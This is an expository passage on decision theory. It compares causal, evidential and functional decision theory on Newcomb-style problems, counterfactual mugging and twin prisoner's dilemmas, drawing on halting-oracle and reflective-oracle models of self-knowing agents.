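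Ruling out these probabilities doesn't reconcile CDT and FDT, because neither theory's verdict in Newcomb's problem depends on them. The view also doesn't obviously favour two-boxing, since Spohn himself argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box.

Leong concludes, more drastically, that if the description of a problem already fixes what such an agent does, the only answer to "What should she do?" is the one act consistent with the description. Demski disagrees. He imagines a programmer who has to write an agent for the problem, knowing that it will be able to read its own code. The programmer has a real choice between a program that takes the larger bill and one that doesn't. Once it is running, the program has to compare the bills even though its answer is already fixed.

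### An agent with a halting oracle

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published by Vladimir Slepnev in 2011, gives a mathematical model of an agent that reads its own code and still compares its options. Slepnev credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. The agent uses it to find out what a formal system, S, can prove, where S might be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. To test a statement, the agent checks whether a program that searches through every possible proof in S for a proof of that statement would ever stop. If it would, S proves the statement.

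The world is a program, U, that contains the agent, A. In Newcomb's problem, U puts $1,000 in one box. It puts $1,000,000 in the other if A returns 1 (one-boxing) and nothing if A returns 2 (two-boxing). U then pays out according to what A returns. A can read its own code and U's.

In logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, and the model has to keep this from leading the agent to a bad choice. Suppose an agent choosing between $1 and $100 finds a proof that it takes the $1. It can then prove "if I take the $100, I lose $1,000", because the "if" clause is false. If it acts on that, it takes the $1, which makes the clause false. The reasoning contains no false statement, but the agent gets $99 less than it could have, like the EDT agent who was certain of the $1. Slepnev had earlier tried limiting the length of the proofs, but nothing in the problem determined what the limit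 should be.

The oracle version has three steps:

1. If S proves that A does not return some act, return that act at once. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe.
2. For each act, look for a payoff such that S proves "if A returns this act, U pays this much". If there is no such proof for some act, give up.
3. Return the act with the highest payoff found.

S can prove the sensible conditionals, that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, from the code of U alone. Suppose S also proved a silly one, such as "if A returns 1, U pays $42". Since U cannot pay two different amounts, S could combine this with the sensible conditional to prove that A does not return 1. But step 1 would then make A return 1, so S would have proved something false. This can't happen as long as S is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths. Only the sensible conditionals remain, so A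 takes one box.

The same argument shows why S cannot prove what the agent will do. If S proved that A returns 1, it would also prove that A does not return 2, and step 1 would make A return 2. Slepnev can prove that A returns 1 because he assumes that S is sound, which S cannot prove about itself. A stronger system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that S is sound and therefore that A returns 1.

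The agent's ignorance therefore doesn't come from a shortage of time or memory, since it has access to everything that S can prove. But the agent isn't logically omniscient. The oracle answers every question about ordinary programs but not every question about programs that consult the oracle, and A is one of those. No omniscient agent could follow the three steps. If S were replaced with the set of all truths, that set would include the truth that A does not return some particular act. Step 1 would then make A return that act, which is a contradiction. The model shows that an agent needs only a little logical ignorance to compare its options, but it must not know which act it will return, and a self-knowing omniscient agent would know that.

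The model gets FDT's answer without a dependency graph. U calls A once to fill the box and once to pay out, and a conditional about what A returns covers both calls. Slepnev says the proof also transfers to a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, but he had no good solution for players who run different programs or have different payoffs. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* argues that the algorithm fails if payoffs can be any real number, because even with an oracle the agent cannot always tell which of two such numbers is larger. The paper proposes a method that needs no oracle. *From halting oracles to modal logic* restates Slepnev's model in the logic of provability, starting with a world that pays 10 for one act and 5 for the other.

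A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested replacing step 1 with a small chance of error. Each copy of the agent would have a tiny probability of acting at random, so no act would have probability zero and the agent could condition on any of them. Slepnev replied that this solves Newcomb's problem only if the errors happen in both copies together, and he is right. Suppose first that the errors are independent. If the agent knows that her program two-boxes, she one-boxes only when her own copy makes an error. The predictor's copy has almost certainly two-boxed as usual, so one-boxing is worth almost nothing and two-boxing about $1,000. If she knows that her program one-boxes, the box is almost certainly full when she two-boxes by error, and she gets $1,001,000. Two-boxing is better in both cases, as CDT says. But if the errors always happen in both copies together, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000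 and two-boxing $1,000, as FDT says. So even an agent who knows every theorem still needs to be told how the errors are connected.

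## An agent who can work out the prediction

A self-knowing omniscient agent who also has the predictor's program and data can derive the forecast, so she knows what is in the closed box. Suppose she works out that it holds the million. Taking both boxes now seems worth exactly $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, with no probabilities involved. An ordinary person could learn the same thing by looking inside the box, so we can ask whether proving what is in the box differs from seeing it.

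### Seeing the money

In 2006, Gary Drescher described a version with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts the million in box B if it predicts that the agent will take only box B on seeing both boxes full. Its forecasts are again 99% accurate. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

CDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000, so it recommends two-boxing. EDT gives the same figures, because an agent who can already see the money learns nothing more about it from her choice. FDT recommends one-boxing. Its graph has one variable for the output of the agent's decision function when she sees a full box and another for its output when she sees an empty one. She has seen a full box, so she intervenes on the first variable instead of updating her probabilities. The prediction determines what she sees, and therefore which output controls her body.

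Let *q* be the probability that she takes both boxes if she sees that box B is empty. If her function returns one-boxing for a full box, the predictor fills the box 99% of the time and she gets the million. Otherwise she faces an empty box and gets $1,000 with probability *q*. If her function returns two-boxing for a full box, she finds one only when the predictor makes a mistake:

> One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*
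>
> Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

The correct value of *q* is 1, because the predictor doesn't consider what she would do with an empty box, so she may as well take the $1,000. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the first term for two-boxing as "$110,00". Their formula for this problem also lists the full box as a condition, which would make two-boxing worth $1,001,000, but their calculation leaves that condition out.)

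The agent is looking at a million dollars, yet she values taking it together with another thousand at $11,000, because she reasons that if her function returned two-boxing here, she would probably be looking at an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Parfit's hitchhiker is in the same position when she reaches the city and must decide whether to pay the driver. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such intuitions depend too much on how someone tells the story.

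They also argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent would pay to be blindfolded in front of the transparent boxes, because she knows that seeing the money would lead her to take both. This argument doesn't work against CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them, so a blindfold is worth nothing to her once the predictor has made its forecast.

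### Proving that the money is there

In this case, box B is closed again, but the agent can derive its contents. For CDT and EDT, proving what is in the box has the same effect as seeing it. If she proves that the box is full, her probability that it is full becomes 1, and CDT recommends two-boxing. EDT does too, provided that she hasn't already ruled out two-boxing, because conditioning on either act leaves a probability of 1 unchanged.

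In FDT's formula, an observation is one of the function's inputs, but a theorem isn't. An omniscient agent has been certain of every theorem from the start, so she intervenes on the same variable as she would if nobody had shown her the predictor's program. If her graph has an arrow from that variable to the forecast, the intervention overrides her certainty about the forecast, just as it overrides her certainty about her own act. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so she one-boxes even though she has proved that the opaque box is full.

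But that arrow is harder to justify than it was when she didn't know the forecast. The predictor's program and data determine its output, so "this program returns one-boxing on these data" is a mathematical truth, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. To use the arrow, she has to suppose that the predictor's output changes with her function's output while the sum stays the same. If she can find the predictor's output by running its program, without considering her own function, she may see no reason to treat it differently from the sum. If she then holds the forecast fixed, FDT would recommend taking both boxes.

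### Outthinking the predictor

An agent who holds the forecast fixed can end up with less money. Suppose the predictor's computer is too small to simulate the agent, but the predictor can reason about her in general terms. It works out that she will run its program, learn the forecast, treat it as settled and take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty. She runs the program, finds that it forecasts two-boxing, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. She might have got the million if she had been unable to run the program. Decision theorists who work on FDT call this problem *agent simulates predictor*.

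Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle takes one box in the ordinary problem, but the same method fails here. In his model, the world program makes its forecast by running the agent's code, so the formal system S can't prove what the forecast is without also proving what the agent does. The small predictor reaches its answer without running her code, so S can prove that answer by following the predictor's steps. S can therefore prove "if the agent takes one box, she gets nothing", and she takes both boxes.

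Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with a game they credit to Slepnev. A person and an agent who can simulate that person each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The person has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9 and expects the agent to adjust to that. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor "loses", as if the person's ignorance gave him the advantage of moving first.

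The agent could do better by choosing a rule before running the simulation. If the person understands the rule and responds to it as well as he can, the results are:

| Agent's rule | Person writes | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Write whatever is left after the person's number | 10 | $0 |
| Always write 5 | 5 | $5 |
| Always write 9 | 1 | $9 |

This is the main reason to want an agent to be updateless about logical facts as well as observations. Such an agent would choose her rule using the probabilities she had before working out what the other player would do, and then keep to it. In Newcomb's problem, she would adopt the rule of taking one box whatever the simulation shows, and a predictor that reasoned about her rule would fill the box.

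The strategy has risks. If the person has only heard that the agent is clever, and would write 9 whatever rule she follows, she gets nothing by always writing 5. Two agents who each commit to 9 also get nothing. Each would have done better to learn of the other's commitment before making her own, so using what one has proved isn't always a mistake.

### A bet on a digit of pi

Counterfactual mugging raises the same question without a forecast that the agent can derive. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs her $100. CDT and EDT therefore recommend refusing, while an updateless version of FDT recommends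 paying. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski uses this problem to distinguish being updateless from merely evaluating policies. An agent who evaluates policies using everything she now knows will still refuse, because she knows that the coin landed tails.

The coin can be replaced with a distant digit of pi. The predictor asks for the $100 if the digit is odd and pays the $10,000 if it is even, subject to the same forecast about whether she would pay. Neither side has computed the digit when the predictor sets the terms. A limited reasoner then gives each possibility 50% and would gladly commit to paying. If she is updateless about logic, she pays even after learning that the digit is odd. A programmer who had to write the agent's code before computing the digit would want her to pay in that case.

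An omniscient agent never assigned that 50% probability. If the digit is odd, she has always been certain that it is, so paying is worth −$100 even by her earliest probabilities.

| Agent asked to pay | Coin | Digit of pi |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, limited or omniscient | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updateless FDT, limited | Pays | Pays |
| Updateless FDT, omniscient | Pays | Refuses |

The different-agents explanation is right for the digit of pi. CDT and updateless FDT give a limited reasoner opposite advice, but they agree once she knows every logical truth. This result doesn't extend to Newcomb's problem, because a forecast based on a model of her reasoning depends on her decision function, unlike the digit. The omniscient agent also still pays when the predictor uses a coin, so logical omniscience doesn't end her general disagreement with CDT about being updateless.

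She could pay on the digit by using the probabilities of some less knowledgeable reasoner, but she would have to choose which one. Demski regards this as a basic problem for updateless theories. He asks which prior an agent should use and how much information she should ignore, and wonders whether realistic agents have a prior at all or just a succession of partly coherent beliefs. He thinks it is reasonable to believe, as he sometimes has, that being updateless is "doomed" and that agents will need some other reason to pay in counterfactual mugging. He admits that his own approach to voting is ad hoc. To estimate how many other people's votes go with hers, a voter looks at how strongly their decisions correlate with her own, then asks how much that correlation would change if she forgot some of what she knows. He expects it would usually increase a lot.

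### Who knows her act better

Self-knowledge can weaken a correlation in the same way. Joe Carlsmith asked Demski whether EDT without updatelessness takes both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Demski answered that an EDT agent would learn from experience to take one box if the predictor knows her act better than she does. If her own knowledge is at least as good as the predictor's, it screens off her act from the forecast, and she learns to take both.

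Suppose an agent always plans to take both boxes, but one time in a hundred her hand slips and she takes only box B. If the predictor foresees the slips, she finds the million whenever she one-boxes. She can't predict her slips from her plan, so her act is still evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking only box B. If the predictor knows only her plan, the box is empty even when she slips. She already knew her plan, so her act gives her no further evidence, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Slepnev's discussion has the same two ways that errors could be connected, but this agent can find out which one applies by keeping a record.

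Demski thinks a CDT agent who learned causal structure from experience would reach the same conclusions. If the predictor foresees even her slips, every experiment she tries will look as though her act controls the box's contents. He acknowledges that this argument relies on contentious assumptions about how such an agent learns. Most causal decision theorists would say that she already knows the predictor filled the box before she acted, and that no run of matching results should change her mind.

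| | Predictor knows her act better | She knows it at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, standard | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| CDT, learning causes from experience | One box | Two boxes |
| EDT | One box | Two boxes |
| FDT, if the forecast depends on her function | One box | One box |

An omniscient agent who can't tell whether she runs Solo or Duo knows less about her act than a predictor who has scanned her. If she knows which program she runs, she has worked out what it returns, so a predictor can do better only by knowing about contingent events such as a slip of the hand. If she can foresee those too, nobody knows her act better than she does, and by Demski's condition EDT should recommend taking both boxes. But she is now certain of her act, so EDT has no alternative to compare it with, and an EDT agent who is certain that she will one-box still does so. Demski's condition therefore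 describes agents who have nearly complete self-knowledge but keep a little doubt. Standard CDT and FDT disagree about what the agent should do however much she knows about herself.

### An agent who does the opposite

An agent who can work out the forecast can also act to make it false. Suppose her program runs the predictor's program, then takes both boxes if the forecast is one-boxing and only box B if it is two-boxing. Any forecast about her is then wrong. If the predictor tries to simulate her while she simulates it, neither calculation finishes. So no predictor can be infallible about every agent if some agents can work out its forecasts.

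In Newcomb's problem, working out the prediction doesn't change what a CDT or FDT agent does. The CDT agent still takes both boxes, and an FDT agent whose graph connects her function to the forecast still takes one, so the predictor can forecast either choice correctly. But in Death in Damascus, a CDT agent who learned Death's forecast would always go to the other city, so Death could not be infallible about her. An FDT agent stays in Damascus, and Death can predict that.

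The rule in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem avoids the contradiction because it depends only on what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Suppose she would take both boxes if box B were full but only box B if it were empty. The predictor leaves box B empty, and she takes only that box and gets nothing. The prediction that she would take both if box B were full is still correct. If the rule were instead to fill box B exactly when she will in fact take only that box, the predictor would break the rule whether it filled the box or left it empty.

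### Reflective oracles

A similar contradiction arises between two players who know everything about each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of Matching Pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If each could predict the other's choice, each could always choose the side that wins, but only one player can win. Access to a halting oracle wouldn't make these predictions possible, because a halting oracle can't in general predict a program that consults a halting oracle.

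Fallenstein and colleagues instead imagine an oracle that answers questions about probabilities. A program can ask it whether another program, M, returns 1 with a probability greater than some number *p*. M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can satisfy these conditions for every program that is sure to finish and return 0 or 1, and they call such an oracle *reflective*.

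A program could ask the oracle whether it will return 1 with a probability above one half, then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always return 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Someone who uses the oracle can therefore know the contrary agent's probabilities exactly without knowing what she will do. Separate answers from the oracle are independent, so a predictor who asked it the same question and relied on the answer would be right about her only half the time.

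Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build causal agents. Each agent has a program that calculates what would happen if she performed a given act while every other player's program ran as usual. She asks the oracle which act has the higher expected utility under that calculation, and performs that act. When such agents play together, they always reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing only her own choice. In Matching Pennies, each chooses heads with probability one half.

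Their theorem also applies to the prisoner's dilemma, though it isn't one of their examples. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. The oracle has no tie to break at random, so both defect with certainty. Each can know exactly what the other will do and that they run identical code, but neither fact gives a causal agent a reason to cooperate.

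FDT agents could use the same oracle, but each would need a different program for calculating the results of her act, one that changed both twins' outputs together. With the payoffs from the twin's dilemma, cooperating would then be worth $999,000 more than defecting, so the oracle's answer would favor cooperating. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that an agent already has a program for calculating the results of each act. The oracle can run either program for her, but it can't determine which one she ought to use.

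### Recent work on agents that predict themselves

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) later extended these results to agents who learn about each other. It uses reflective oracles to construct strategies for players who may not know their opponents' strategies or even which game they are playing. A computer could approximate these strategies more and more closely, although we might never be able to tell how close it was. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the game is unknown. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the other players' strategies stay fixed. CDT also holds the other players' strategies fixed when it evaluates a choice, so this result gives a twin no new reason to cooperate.

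Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, reach a different result by having agents predict their own acts along with everything else. Such an agent assigns probabilities to whole universes, each of which combines a policy for her with an environment that may contain other agents. Her beliefs are *coupled* if learning about her own policy would tell her something about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues measure the coupling in a universe by comparing its probability with the product of the separate probabilities of its policy and its environment:

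> S = log [ P(policy and environment) ÷ (P(policy) × P(environment)) ]

If S is zero in every universe, her beliefs are *decoupled*. Meulemans and colleagues prove that she then behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent who doesn't model herself.

A small example shows how much depends on the coupling. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose there are two possible programs, one that cooperates 99% of the time and one that defects 99% of the time. An agent thinks she is equally likely to be running either, and she evaluates her acts by conditioning on them, as EDT does.

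| What she believes | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both players run the same program, but she doesn't know which | 1.96 | 1.04 |
| The other player's program has nothing to do with hers | 1 | 2 |
| Both players run the program that usually defects | 0.02 | 1.02 |

When she doesn't know which program she and her twin share, her beliefs are coupled, S is 1 bit, and she cooperates. If she is certain which program is hers, S is zero, because learning something she already knows can't tell her anything about her twin, and she defects. She would defect even if she were certain that both players ran the program that usually cooperates, since defecting would be worth 2.98 and cooperating 1.98. But defecting would show that she wasn't running that program. Demski's condition likewise predicts that a correlation with another agent stops mattering to EDT once the agent knows herself well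 enough.

Meulemans and colleagues also show that a prior favouring simple universes always produces some coupling on average, because a universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one where every agent is different. Their agents can therefore expect others to act as they do without reading anyone's code. But their definition of coupling excludes an agent who is certain of her own act, because it requires every act to have positive probability so that conditional probabilities are defined.

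Their result therefore clarifies when EDT recommends cooperating, but CDT and FDT still disagree. CDT recommends defecting against a twin whether or not the agent's beliefs are coupled, and FDT recommends cooperating even if she knows which program she and her twin share. Meulemans and colleagues note that anyone who asks what would happen if an agent behaved differently has to make an assumption about the other agents. Classical game theory assumes that the other agents' policies would stay the same, which Meulemans and colleagues think can be wrong when the agents work in similar ways.
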